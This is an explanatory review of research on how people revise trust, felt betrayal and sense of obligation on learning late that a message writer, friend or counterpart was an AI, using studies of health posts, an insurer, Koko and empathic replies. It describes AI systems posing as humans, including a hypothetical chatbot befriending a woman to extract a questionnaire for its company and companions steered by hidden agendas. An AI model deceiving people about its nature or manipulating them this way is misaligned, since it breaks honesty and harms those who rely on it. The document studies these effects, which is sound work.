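# How people change trust and obligations on learning a counterpart was an AI

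## What does it mean to learn afterwards that a counterpart was an AI?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can write messages that readers take for a person's, so some people talk, bargain or make friends with an AI without knowing it and only find out later. Late disclosure means telling people only at that later point or letting them find out, while upfront disclosure means telling them before the exchange or at its start. Psychologists, economists and researchers in human–computer interaction have begun to study what people change their minds about after late disclosure, though most of their experiments still use upfront disclosure.

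Suppose that Ruth, new in town, gets a message from a stranger called Tom who saw her post in a gardening group. They write to each other every evening for a week. Tom explains how to save her tomato plants, asks how her mother's operation went and sends her a short poem about the garden. Ruth promises to fill in a long questionnaire for him. On the eighth day she learns that Tom was an AI and that the questionnaire belongs to the company that ran the AI.

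The tomato advice worked, so Ruth may still believe that her counterpart (the other party in the exchange) knew about tomatoes. She has more reason to doubt that anyone wished her mother well, and she now knows that the messages misled her about who was writing. Her beliefs about competence, goodwill and honesty can change separately. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, call these three ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit. Integrity is following principles that person finds acceptable, and it includes matching words with deeds.

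Mayer and colleagues also propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before there is much evidence of goodwill, and that goodwill matters more as time passes. They were writing about workplaces, but if the pattern also holds for a week of friendly messages, learning on the eighth day that the counterpart was an AI does a different kind of damage from learning it on the first, because by then much of Ruth's trust is based on kindness that she has to reinterpret.

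Ruth's feeling of closeness need not follow her beliefs. She may know that nobody was there and still miss the evening messages. The value of what she received is a separate question. The advice's value depends on how much it helped the tomatoes, while the poem may have pleased her mainly because she thought someone had meant it.

Ruth might think her promise to fill in the questionnaire lapsed because she gave it under a false impression, in which case a lie from a human would also have released her. Or she might think that nobody can owe a machine anything, which would release her even if the AI had been honest from the start. She might also decide that the promise still holds because the questionnaire she agreed to fill in still exists. All three positions are coherent, and a study that records only whether she fills it in cannot distinguish between them.

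In each of these ways, Ruth is doing what psychologists call reappraisal, which means judging a past exchange again in light of new information and often remembering it differently. She took the question about her mother's operation as a kindness on Tuesday, but by the following week the same question may look to her like a technique.

### Counterpart, drafter and delegate

In Ruth's case, the AI was the counterpart. If Tom exists and had a chatbot write his messages for him, the AI is a drafter, and researchers call this AI-mediated communication. *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, by Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, follows the usual definition from Hancock and colleagues and defines it as communication between people in which a computer agent changes, adds to or generates messages on a communicator's behalf. In this case, Tom may have cared about Ruth's mother, but Ruth has to reconsider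 how much of himself he put into saying so.

An AI can also act as a delegate. Tom tells a software agent to sell his lawnmower, and the agent finds Ruth, haggles with her and closes the deal. Tom is the principal, the person for whom the agent acts, and he may never read any of the conversation. Ruth's bargain is still with him, so she owes him the money and can complain to him if something goes wrong.

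Drafters and delegates differ by degree. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (2025) uses "autonomy" to mean the extent to which an AI works on messages without the sender's supervision, and a drafter with enough autonomy becomes a delegate. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) describes a range of four arrangements. At one end, a person requests AI text and passes it on; at the other, the AI itself collects and shares the views of several people.

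Sahebi and colleagues asked people to judge a human who had sent or posted a text. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) did the same with a fictitious author in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*. These ratings help show how people judge someone who used AI to draft a text, but they are weak evidence about how people react on learning that a friend never existed.

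### How researchers measure trust, felt betrayal and obligation

Mayer and colleagues define trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control it. The definition covers only an identifiable party whom the truster sees as acting with a will of its own. Ruth thought Tom was such a party. She must now decide, among other things, whether the AI qualifies or only the company behind it does.

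Most researchers measure trust by questionnaire. Sahebi and colleagues asked people to rate how dependable, honest, reliable, sincere and trustworthy a writer seemed, each on a scale from 1 to 7, and combined the ratings into one score. A drop in that score doesn't show which belief changed. Nakano and colleagues measured trustworthiness, caring and competence separately, with six statements for each, and added statements on how likable the author seemed and whether the reader wanted further contact. Strictly, these questionnaires measure perceived trustworthiness rather than trust, because respondents risk nothing by answering.

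Economists study trust by having people play a trust game for money. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) reviews the best-known version in detail. One player gets $10 and may send any part of it to an anonymous second player. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player can keep all of it or return some. If the first player sends $5, the second receives $15, and the first comes out ahead only if more than $5 comes back. Economists use the amount sent as their measure of trust and the amount returned as their measure of trustworthiness.

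Other motives affect both measures. A generous player may send money without expecting any back, so Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi recommend subtracting what the same person gives in a game where the recipient can return nothing. Players who send money also risk both losing it and being cheated by somebody. Economists use the term betrayal aversion for disliking being cheated more than losing the same sum by chance. The measures are even harder to interpret when the second player is an AI. People might send less because a machine has no use for money, or more because losing to a machine doesn't upset them, even if their view of its honesty hasn't changed.

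Felt betrayal is the reported sense that someone relied upon has broken faith, which philosophers distinguish from disappointment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry starts from Annette Baier's claim that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Someone whose alarm clock breaks is disappointed, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by the clock. For Baier, the difference is that trust relies on the other's goodwill. The entry gives the case of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes to daydream about them. His conduct is reliable, but they would stop trusting him if they knew his reason. Ruth is in a similar position, since the news changes her understanding of why the messages were written but not the messages themselves.

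*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that most philosophers who cite Baier overlook her phrase "or at least let down" and so treat every breach of trust as a betrayal. The same criticism applies to questionnaires, because a participant who gives a high rating for betrayal may mean only that the other side let her down.

Researchers can look for signs of obligation, the sense of owing something, in what people do. One sign is how much money people return in a trust game, compared with how much they give a player who did nothing to earn it, since some would give money anyway. Another is whether they comply with a request. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), for example, a week of chats ended with a request to install an app. But people may also comply out of trust or politeness, or because the app looks useful. And if the request comes before they learn that their counterpart was an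 AI, their response can't show what they feel they owe afterwards.

### Ways to study the discovery

In the most common experiment, researchers give everyone the same material but first tell a randomly chosen half that it comes from an AI. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), one group read that a policy text came from an "expert AI model" and another read that it came from a human policy expert. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the method in live conversations, with an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner on screen throughout. Because labels are assigned at random, a difference between the groups is a label effect, meaning a change in judgment or behaviour caused by believing that the same words came from an AI.

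A label study cannot measure betrayal, because someone who reads "AI-generated" before the first line never relies on the writer being human and has no past exchange to reappraise. If Ruth had seen the banner on the first evening, she might have liked Tom less or stopped writing, but she would not have had a week of messages to reconsider.

Researchers can also do the reverse and label an AI as human, as *Love, Lies, and Language Models* did for seven days. This shows how much people trust and feel close to an AI when they don't discount its messages for coming from one. Participants learn the truth only in the debrief, when researchers must explain the deception, so researchers learn how people react to the discovery only if they keep asking questions at that point. Ethics boards also rightly keep the stakes of such deceptions low, so the experiments are much milder than the cases that do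 the most harm.

Studies that randomly assign people to early or late disclosure come closer to answering the question. Long, Oyewole and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, showed 1,500 American adults four health messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Some participants saw a notice on each message saying that an AI had generated it, while others were told this only after the last message, just before they rated the agency. The messages were actually the CDC's own, taken from its Instagram account. Long (2025), in *Perceptions of AI-generated news*, similarly compared an AI byline with a late notice for news articles. Since both groups end up believing that an AI was involved, the difference in trust between them can reveal a concealment penalty, the further loss of trust caused by hiding the AI's involvement.

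The design of the health experiment limits what it can show. Participants rated each message right after reading it, so the late group had already judged the messages when they learned about the AI, and only their views of the agency could change in response. The late group also answered the questions about the agency with the news fresh in mind, while the early group had had four messages to get used to it, so some of any gap between the groups may reflect how recent the news was rather than concealment. Reading a public agency's posts for a few minutes is also very different from spending a week with Tom. To match Ruth's case, researchers would have to let a relationship form and then randomise when people learn the truth.

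Ratings taken before and after disclosure measure the change in judgment directly. Nakano and colleagues had 261 people in Japan read short texts, including apology letters, diary entries and news reports, and rate each text's author. They then told the readers what percentage of the text an AI had generated or edited, highlighted those parts, asked the same questions again and asked readers to explain any change. (An AI had written all the texts, and the percentages were invented.) Comparing each reader's ratings with their own earlier ones makes small shifts visible.

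But readers can tell what the researchers are looking for. Someone who rates the same 27 statements again after learning about the AI will reasonably infer that the answers should change, and repeating the old ones can look like inattention. Psychologists call such cues demand characteristics. Nakano and colleagues strengthened them by revealing the study's true purpose between the two ratings, and they don't include this problem among the four limitations they list. Their design does provide a partial check, because some readers learned that the AI's share was 0%, but that is still new and flattering information about the author. A cleaner check would be to have a group rate the texts twice without telling them anything in between.

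Interviews have a milder form of the same weakness. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat with a companion called Day for about a month, then showed them the hidden strategies and user profiles that had steered it. Participants knew from the start that Day was an AI, so the reveal concerned its agenda. The interviewers sensibly had participants go through their chat histories before the reveal, since knowing the strategy could have altered their accounts. Afterwards, they asked how the knowledge had changed participants' view of past conversations. This question asks directly about reappraisal, but it assumes that participants' views had changed.

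Imagined scenarios are the cheapest method, and they can cover situations that no ethics board would let researchers create. Sahebi and colleagues showed people an email or post in praise of remote work by someone called JT, then told them that it had been written by JT, by an AI, or by JT with an AI's help. *AI-washing* (2025) independently varied what a firm said about its use of AI and what it did, so that some participants judged a firm that used AI and denied it, and measured feelings of betrayal by questionnaire. This design cleanly separates the effect of lying from the effect of using AI. But the participants have lost nothing, and their answers may reflect a judgment of the firm more than a feeling of being hurt. Participants may also miss a key detail of the scenario. In Sahebi and colleagues' experiment, 22% of those told that an AI alone had written the text could not say so when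 asked, compared with 4% of those told that a human had.

### Reading an effect size

Scales differ from study to study, so researchers often convert a difference between groups into Cohen's d, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). In an invented example, people who hear about the AI early rate their trust at 5.0 out of 7 on average, people who hear late rate it at 4.4, and the standard deviation is 1.2. The gap of 0.6 is half a standard deviation, so d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The groups still overlap a great deal when d is 0.5. A randomly chosen person who heard early will be more trusting than a randomly chosen person who heard late about 64% of the time.

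A confidence interval shows how precisely a study has estimated an effect. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. With 100 people in each group, the interval around that d of 0.5 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. With 20 in each group, it runs from about −0.1 to 1.1, which includes zero, so timing might make no difference.

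Effect sizes (d) from before-and-after studies are not always comparable, because some researchers divide the average shift by the standard deviation of the ratings, and others by the standard deviation of the individual shifts, which is often smaller. The same average drop of 0.6 points gives a d of 0.5 when divided by a ratings standard deviation of 1.2, and 0.75 when divided by a shift standard deviation of 0.8.

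## Do people react to the AI or to having been misled?

When Ruth learns on the eighth day that Tom was an AI, she also learns that someone hid this from her for a week. Either discovery could lower her trust. She might place little value on kind words from an AI, even if it had told her what it was. She might also resent being deceived for a week, even if Tom had been a human pretending to be someone else. To tell these reactions apart, researchers need to know how people in her position feel when they are told about the AI at the start.

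### Splitting the change in two

Suppose that three groups read the same messages. One group never hears about an AI, another sees a label from the beginning, and the last learns about the AI only at the end. All of them then rate how far they trust the sender. The total change at a late disclosure is the gap between the late group and the group that never hears, and it splits into two parts:

total change = label effect + concealment penalty

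(late − never) = (upfront − never) + (late − upfront)

The two sides are always equal because the upfront group's average is added once and subtracted once, so their equality doesn't prove that each part measures what its name says. "Late minus upfront" reflects everything that differs between hearing late and hearing early, including how fresh the news is and how damning the announcement sounds.

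Two extra groups would help separate reactions to the AI from reactions to having been misled. One group could learn at the end that a hired human copywriter had secretly written the messages. If they lost as much trust as people who learned about a secret AI, the secrecy would explain the loss and the AI would hardly matter. The other group could learn that the AI label had been left off by accident, so they would still be surprised but not deliberately misled. None of the experiments below has either group, so their estimates of the concealment penalty are rough.

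The formula also assumes that people who never hear about an AI believe a human wrote the text. This assumption is usually reasonable for polished writing. Participants in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) did not know that an AI had altered some of the posts, and they found those posts as trustworthy as the human ones. Readers of research abstracts seem to be warier. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues. Readers who saw no statement about AI began to speculate about where the text had come from, while a statement settled their suspicions and made the text seem more trustworthy. Where people already suspect an AI, the "never" group has lost some trust before the experiment starts, so a label can look harmless or even helpful.

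Reactions to the AI and reactions to having been misled are easiest to separate when the text is fixed. If Ruth had seen a label on the first evening, she might have told Tom less about her mother, and his replies would have changed too. Comparing the labelled week with the unlabelled one would then mean comparing two different conversations. Partly for this reason, the evidence that separates the two reactions comes from social media posts, news articles and imagined scenarios, with hardly any from relationships.

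### The CDC's health messages

The experiment by Long and colleagues on CDC messages comes closest to the three-group design. They collected the data in December 2024, aiming for a representative sample of US adults, and randomly assigned the 1,500 participants to five groups. One group saw the four posts with no mention of AI. Another saw a badge and caption saying that the CDC had not used AI. A third saw a notice that AI had edited the message, a fourth saw a notice that AI had generated it, and the fifth was the late group.

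The posts dealt with antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss. After each one, participants rated how accurate, authentic and believable it was and answered two factual questions about its content. At the end, they all rated the CDC's trustworthiness, expertise and transparency. The late group read a notice that, according to recent news reports, the CDC had used generative AI for posts like these and chosen not to disclose it. This is exposure, meaning late disclosure by a third party, and the notice ruled out an innocent explanation for the nondisclosure.

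On a 7-point scale, the agency's trustworthiness averaged 5.62 among people who had not been told of any AI use (the no-mention and denial groups together). It was 0.01 lower among those who saw an upfront notice and 0.51 lower in the late group. The label therefore had almost no effect on trust in the agency, while the concealment penalty, the gap between the late and upfront groups, was 0.50 points. Its 95% interval, calculated from the reported test statistic, is roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.43, so the penalty is equivalent to a d of about 0.35, between small and medium.

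Long and colleagues conclude that early disclosure did the source no harm, although they also report that disclosure lowered the CDC's trustworthiness by 0.18 points. The 0.18 pools all three groups that learned about the AI. Trustworthiness fell by 0.01 in two of them and by 0.51 in the other, which averages out at about 0.18 if the groups were equally large. The conclusion is right for trustworthiness. It is less secure for expertise, where they give only a pooled drop of 0.19, so an upfront notice may have made the agency look a little less expert.

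The upfront notice lowered the messages' credibility by 0.18 points, from a very high 6.19. Whether the notice said "edited" or "generated" made no detectable difference. This suggests that softer wording may not reduce the penalty, although Long and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which a fuller explanation of the AI's limited role removed the penalty for news headlines.

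People also learned less from labelled posts. Long and colleagues describe the loss as 17% less information, which overstates it, because the 17% is the fall in the odds of a correct answer. Participants as a whole got about 79% of the questions right, and a 17% fall in the odds from that level lowers the score to about 76%, a loss of some three percentage points. The loss is small, but the badge alone probably didn't cause it by distracting people, because the denial badge looked much the same and those who saw it learned as much as those who saw no badge.

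Disclosing the AI use upfront earned the CDC little credit. The upfront groups rated it 0.11 points more transparent than the groups that had heard of no AI use, a difference that chance could easily produce. They rated it clearly more transparent than the late group did. So an upfront notice seems to have protected the agency from a later loss without improving its standing, though it also made the messages slightly weaker.

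The CDC experiment couldn't show whether exposure would have lowered the credibility of the posts as well as the agency's, but the news experiment by Long suggests that it might. Among 997 participants, a byline crediting an AI, alone or together with a human, made no significant difference to how credible, readable or useful an article seemed. But when AI use was hidden and disclosed only later, both the source and the content lost credibility. Long calls these results preliminary, but in both experiments people minded the hiding of AI use much more than the use itself.

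### The insurer that denied using AI

An experiment about health insurance points the other way. In *AI-washing*, Greg Nyilasy and Harsha Gangadharbatla asked 401 Americans to imagine shopping for a policy and finding a company called PWXL, which claimed either that it used AI to provide its services or that it didn't. A few months later, the customer in the scenario fell ill, found that the policy covered less than expected, and then learned whether the company had used AI to calculate the coverage. Each participant read one of the four combinations of claim and truth.

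Participants rated felt betrayal on a 7-point scale by saying how far they felt cheated, betrayed and lied to, and how far they thought the company had meant to exploit or abuse them. Betrayal averaged 4.37 when the company truthfully said it used no AI, 5.06 when it truthfully said it did, and 5.51 when it denied using AI and used it anyway. These averages can stand in for the three groups in the formula:

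5.51 − 4.37 = (5.06 − 4.37) + (5.51 − 5.06)

1.14 = 0.69 + 0.45

About 60% of the extra betrayal is thus associated with the AI and 40% with the denial. These figures come from subtracting the averages published by Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, who do not make this split but compare each false claim with a truthful claim in the same words. The same subtraction can be done for the other two things they measured, the customer's attitude to the company and likelihood of renewing.

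| Outcome (7-point scales) | No AI | AI, disclosed | AI, hidden or denied | Label effect | Concealment penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the CDC, Long and colleagues | 5.62 | 5.61 | 5.11 | −0.01 | −0.50 |
| Betrayal by the insurer, *AI-washing* | 4.37 | 5.06 | 5.51 | +0.69 | +0.45 |
| Attitude to the insurer, *AI-washing* | 3.39 | 2.49 | 2.12 | −0.90 | −0.37 |
| Likelihood of renewing, *AI-washing* | 3.06 | 2.04 | 1.95 | −1.02 | −0.09 |

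The reaction to the AI most outweighs the reaction to the lie in the renewal figures. Customers who had known that the company used AI were nearly as unwilling to renew as customers who had been told flatly that it didn't, so the lie made people feel worse but gave them little further reason to leave. Both groups were already near the bottom of the scale, though, so there may have been little room for the lie to lower their scores further.

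The published test result implies a standard error of about 0.19 for the difference between any two of these averages. That puts the part of the betrayal due to the AI somewhere between 0.3 and 1.1, and the part due to the denial between 0.1 and 0.8. Both are probably real, but the experiment isn't precise enough to show which is larger.

The shares of the increase from 4.37 to 5.51 also depend heavily on which versions are compared. In the fourth version, the company boasted of AI that it didn't use, and betrayal averaged 5.20. By this comparison, lying adds 0.83 to the average for the honest company that used no AI, and using AI then adds 0.31, so the lie accounts for the larger part of the increase. The comparison with the company that admitted its AI fits late disclosure better, because both groups of customers end up knowing about the same AI and differ in whether the company hid it.

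The AI most likely mattered so much more at PWXL than at the CDC because the insurer's AI had set a disappointing payout, while the CDC's supposed AI had written good advice about sore throats. Telling customers in advance that a machine will decide their claim doesn't make a low payout easier to accept. However, this explanation is untested, because every participant in the insurance experiment got the low payout. A version in which the AI paid out generously would test it.

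The label effect in this design also includes some surprise, because customers of the "honest" AI company had been told only that it used AI in its services. They learned later, along with everyone else, that the AI had worked out their coverage. The outcomes also differ, since ratings of a real agency's trustworthiness draw on years of reputation, whereas ratings of betrayal by a made-up insurer follow a bad experience. Even customers of the company that used no AI and told no lie scored above the midpoint for betrayal.

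### Admitting AI use and getting caught

The label effect looks larger when individuals, rather than institutions like the CDC and the insurer, admit to using AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people who disclosed AI use lost trust across a variety of tasks. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that the work included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor dropped 16% when they learned of AI grading, and clients placed 20% less trust in graphic designers who disclosed AI use. Institutions can also lose trust this way, as investors trusted firms 18% less after their advertisements disclosed AI use.

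The penalty for disclosing AI use remained even when the person said that the AI had only proofread the work or that a human had checked its output. It was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear. Schilke and Reimann also found the penalty whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

These experiments mostly measure the combined effect of an AI label and an admission, because one person says "I used AI" and the comparison person says nothing. Some of the later experiments in *The transparency dilemma* compared admission with exposure, and exposure lowered trust more. Schilke, quoted by Ober, says the worst possible outcome for trust is when a third party reveals the AI use, for instance after running a detector. Since admitting AI use also lowers trust, people seem to react both to an individual's use of AI and to having been misled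 about it.

When AI use is exposed rather than admitted, the news comes from someone else, shows that the person kept quiet, and often arrives later. Choi and Zo (2026), in *How the Source of AI Disclosure Shapes Psychological Mechanisms and User Responses*, tried to isolate the effect of who delivers the news. Participants imagined learning about AI on a platform from either the platform itself or other users, and those who heard it from other users reported a greater loss of trust and a stronger sense of betrayal. This result is preliminary because the study had only 60 participants. If half of them read each version, even an observed d of 0.5 would have a confidence interval from about zero to one.

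If the result holds up, some of the 0.50 points in the CDC experiment may be a penalty for getting caught, because the late group learned about the AI from news reports. An agency that admitted it late, but before any journalist asked, might lose less. The experiment didn't test this, because no group heard a late admission from the CDC itself.

Sahebi and colleagues use the term "disclosure paradox" for the awkward position of people who use AI and want to be honest about it. Their 547 participants rated the importance of disclosing AI help at 5.40 out of 7. Yet their trust in JT, the supposed sender of an email or social media post about remote work, averaged about 5.6 when JT had written the text alone and 4.1 when they learned that an AI had written it alone. When an AI had helped JT, trust fell to 4.80 for the social media post, but for the work email it was 5.38, too close to the human-only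 score to count as a drop.

The word "paradox" fits this experiment loosely, because the researchers, not JT, revealed who had written the text. The penalty could therefore include some annoyance at JT for passing off an AI's work as his own. People also did not foresee their own reaction, which is perhaps the more telling result. When asked how they would view a text whose writer disclosed AI help, their answers averaged 4.17, where 4 meant neither more negatively nor more positively.

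Taken together, the studies of individuals describe poor incentives for honesty. People who keep quiet about the AI lose nothing unless they are found out. Admitting it brings a moderate and fairly certain penalty, and being exposed brings a larger one. Whether people benefit from honesty therefore depends on the odds of discovery. This calculation matters a good deal for AI agents, and companies that hide their chatbots face it too.

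### Broken expectations, too little effort or dishonesty?

The formula separates the effect of the AI from the effect of hiding it, but doesn't explain why people mind either. One explanation is that people dislike surprises, so they judge the sender more harshly when they expect a human and get something else. In Schilke and Reimann's version of this idea, AI use clashes with the usual way of doing a job, which makes people wonder whether the user is committed and sincere.

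Schilke and Reimann tested this with 94 people in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026). Participants imagined working at a warehouse where the managing director had just sent a colleague a termination notice. Half of them saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the others saw a loading wheel and no mention of AI. Trust in the director was low in both groups, averaging 2.38 among those who saw he had used ChatGPT and 2.81 among the others (d = 0.46). Participants also rated how typical his working practices were, how committed he was to his job and how authentic he seemed.

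Those who learned about ChatGPT rated the director as less typical, less committed and less sincere, and the statistical model fits the proposed sequence, in which seeming unusual leads to seeming uncommitted and insincere. But when Schilke and Reimann included all three ratings at once, how typical he seemed had almost no remaining connection with trust. Seeming unusual apparently affects trust only through what people conclude from it. Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that this is tentative, because they measured the three beliefs but did not manipulate them. People who had already decided not to trust the director may have rated him lower on everything else as a result.

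Two other findings suggest that surprise doesn't fully explain the reaction. *The transparency dilemma* found a penalty for disclosure even when people already knew that AI was involved. And PWXL's customers were hardly more upset when the company promised AI and delivered none (5.20) than when it promised AI and used it (5.06), although the first outcome clearly broke an expectation. Surprise about AI should also fade as its use becomes more common. Nakano and colleagues found that readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant of it, and Ober notes that the penalty for disclosure may fade. Penalties measured in 2024 and 2025 could already be higher than current ones.

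A better explanation for the label effect may be that people had credited the sender with effort. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* gives as one reason for the penalty that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, found that some people will pay to enforce this expectation. British participants counted emojis in five picture grids for a bonus of up to £1, and some could press a button to see an AI's answer. Another 491 people then learned how many times each worker had used the AI. They could spend their own money, with nothing to gain, to destroy that worker's bonus at a rate of five pence for every penny spent.

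On average, participants destroyed 36% of the earnings of workers who had used the AI on every grid, and they destroyed more when a worker had used it more. All the targets had perfect scores, so participants weren't punishing poor work. Some people in such games destroy money for no apparent reason, so part of the 36% has nothing to do with AI. The increase with heavier use is therefore stronger evidence than the average that people were punishing a shortcut. This is a label effect, measured in money, because participants knew about the AI use before deciding how much to destroy.

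Counting emojis has no value apart from the effort, so the task may exaggerate how much effort matters elsewhere. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), readers did not feel a significantly greater need for disclosure when the writer had put in little effort, which surprised the researchers. When Sahebi and colleagues asked people to explain their views of JT, 13% of the comments said that he or his text seemed inauthentic or insincere, and under 2% were about laziness. Readers in Nakano and colleagues' experiment mentioned both lost sincerity and reduced effort, and the sharpest falls came in social and interpersonal writing. Effort probably matters there as a sign of something else, as when spending an hour on a letter to a friend in hospital shows that JT cares.

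*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) considers two explanations for why people who write thanks and apologies with AI help are rated as less warm. Readers may take the use of AI as a sign of bad character, or they may take the message as a weaker sign of good character. Two studies supported the second explanation. On that account, a reader who discounts an AI-assisted apology is left knowing little about the sender, which is milder than concluding that the sender is cold. This would also help explain why the upfront notice didn't change trust in the CDC. A post about strep throat was never much evidence of the agency's good character, so discounting it would make little difference.

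Withdrawn credit can't explain the concealment penalty, though, because people in the upfront and late groups withdraw the same credit. The late group also has a reason to think the sender dishonest. In the CDC experiment, the notice made that reason explicit by stating that the agency had chosen not to disclose its use of AI. Trustworthiness ratings then fell by half a point, and the late group rated the agency less transparent than the upfront groups did. These results fit the view that people were judging integrity, meaning whether words match deeds. They don't show how harshly people would judge AI use that nobody had thought to mention.

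Dishonesty alone isn't enough either. PWXL lied both when it boasted of using AI and when it denied using it. Compared with a truthful company that said the same thing, the false boast raised betrayal by 0.14 points, a difference that could be due to chance, and the false denial raised it by 1.14. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla suggest that customers expect companies to brag about AI and suspect something worse when a company hides it. People seem to judge a lie by its motive, and the motive for hiding that a machine decides their claim is obvious and unflattering.

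People can also suspect deception before they discover any. In the emoji experiment, some workers reported their own AI use and others had theirs recorded. Niszczota and Grützner found that workers who said they had never used the AI lost more money than workers whose records showed no use. Some people who had truthfully done all the counting themselves therefore lost more because others might have lied. Heavy users who admitted their use, however, lost less than heavy users whose use was recorded.

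## What happens when a confidant, friend or date turns out to have been an AI?

People who learn that a confidant was an AI have usually told it something private and taken its reply as a sign that somebody cared, so they have more at stake than people who learn that an AI wrote a health notice. A widely repeated story of such a discovery comes from Koko, a free online service where people post about their troubles and strangers reply with encouragement. In October 2022, Koko began letting its helpers ask GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, for a draft reply, which they could edit, send or reject.

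Koko's co-founder Rob Morris described the trial on Twitter the following January. According to Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), he wrote that Koko had supported about 4,000 people this way. He said they rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than purely human ones and that response times had halved. But he also wrote that "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work".

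Many readers concluded that Koko had kept the AI secret and that the benefit had vanished once it was revealed. But Morris soon wrote in a statement for Koko (2023) that recipients could see when the bot had helped with a message. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* quotes the note they saw as "written in collaboration with Koko Bot", and reports his explanation that the "people" who had learned about the machine were himself and his team. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* points out that this seems to contradict his first account, because people who knew about the AI from the start could not have learned about it later.

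If the later account is right, Koko disclosed the AI's role upfront and the highly rated messages carried an AI label, which is nearly the opposite of the story that spread. Either way, the ratings are weak evidence. Helpers chose whether to use the AI drafts, so the two sets of messages may have come from different kinds of helper, and people may have liked getting a faster reply. Morris told Vice that he had no plan to publish the study.

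Morris, who ran the service, changed his own mind about the AI drafts in the trial. He told Gizmodo that they were well written but formulaic, and that he had learned to recognise them. He compared them to automated congratulations on a work anniversary, which seem insincere by the fourth one. Someone who gets a single kind message on a bad evening has no chance to notice the formula, so Morris's reaction is a poor guide to theirs.

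### Identical kind words under two labels

Controlled experiments give firmer evidence, although most present the label along with the message and so measure the label's effect. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies in which 6,282 people described an emotional situation of their own and received a reply. An AI wrote the replies, but the researchers attributed some to a human. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better afterwards, when they believed a human had written them.

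The gap came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. This makes sense, because a reader can check whether a reply shows an understanding of her problem by comparing it with what she wrote. But she has to infer whether the writer is sorry about it from her beliefs about the writer, which the label changes.

Some participants suspected, without prompting, that the person supposedly replying to them had used an AI, and they found the replies less empathic and supportive. This is the nearest the nine studies come to a person working out the truth alone. But Rubin and colleagues did not assign suspicion at random, and some readers may have suspected an AI because the replies seemed cold. In Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, Anat Perry, one of the researchers, takes the finding as a warning that emotional connection may fade as people come to assume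 that every message is AI-generated.

*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) tested separately the effects of who wrote a reply and who recipients believed had written it. AI-written replies made recipients feel more heard than human-written ones did, but believing a reply came from an AI made them feel less heard. The two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) notes that people in that experiment felt equally heard by a human and an AI when both were labelled accurately.

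Someone like Ruth, who receives AI-written sympathy and believes a person wrote it, gets the more effective words along with the belief that a person meant them. She is likely to feel better than she would have with an ordinary stranger or a labelled chatbot, so she has more comfort to lose when she learns the truth.

Some experiments show no penalty for the label. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) had people read advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. Humans wrote half of the texts and GPT-4 wrote the rest, and the labels varied independently of the true author. In the first of two experiments, 641 people rated the AI's advice well above the humans' advice regardless of the label. They rated the AI's advice 3.91 out of 5 for overall quality when they believed an AI had written it and 4.13 when they believed a human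 had.

That gap of 0.22 points is a d of about 0.2, and it was not significant at the strict threshold Festor and colleagues had set. They conclude that the wording matters more than beliefs about the author. But their result is compatible with a small label effect, since all four of their measures were slightly lower under the AI label. Their readers were also judging advice meant for somebody else, whereas Rubin and colleagues' participants had just described their own troubles and were waiting for an answer. The author's identity probably matters more to people who need comfort than to people who are rating it, and less for advice, which can be good or bad whoever gives it.

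### Rating a message before and after the reveal

In *The illusion of empathy*, Dorigoni and Giardino (2025) tested late disclosure with an imagined scenario. They asked 120 people to picture Anna, who was in hospital and either had just had her first child or was dying. Her friend Roberta had sent flowers and a printed note, signed with love, that wished her strength. Participants rated the note from 1 to 5 for authenticity, respect and creativity. They then learned that Roberta had written it herself, had used ChatGPT, or had asked the florist to write it, and they rated it again.

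| Who wrote the note | Authenticity before | Authenticity after | Respect before | Respect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberta | 3.83 | 4.35 | 4.42 | 4.22 |
| ChatGPT | 3.78 | 2.08 | 4.42 | 3.40 |
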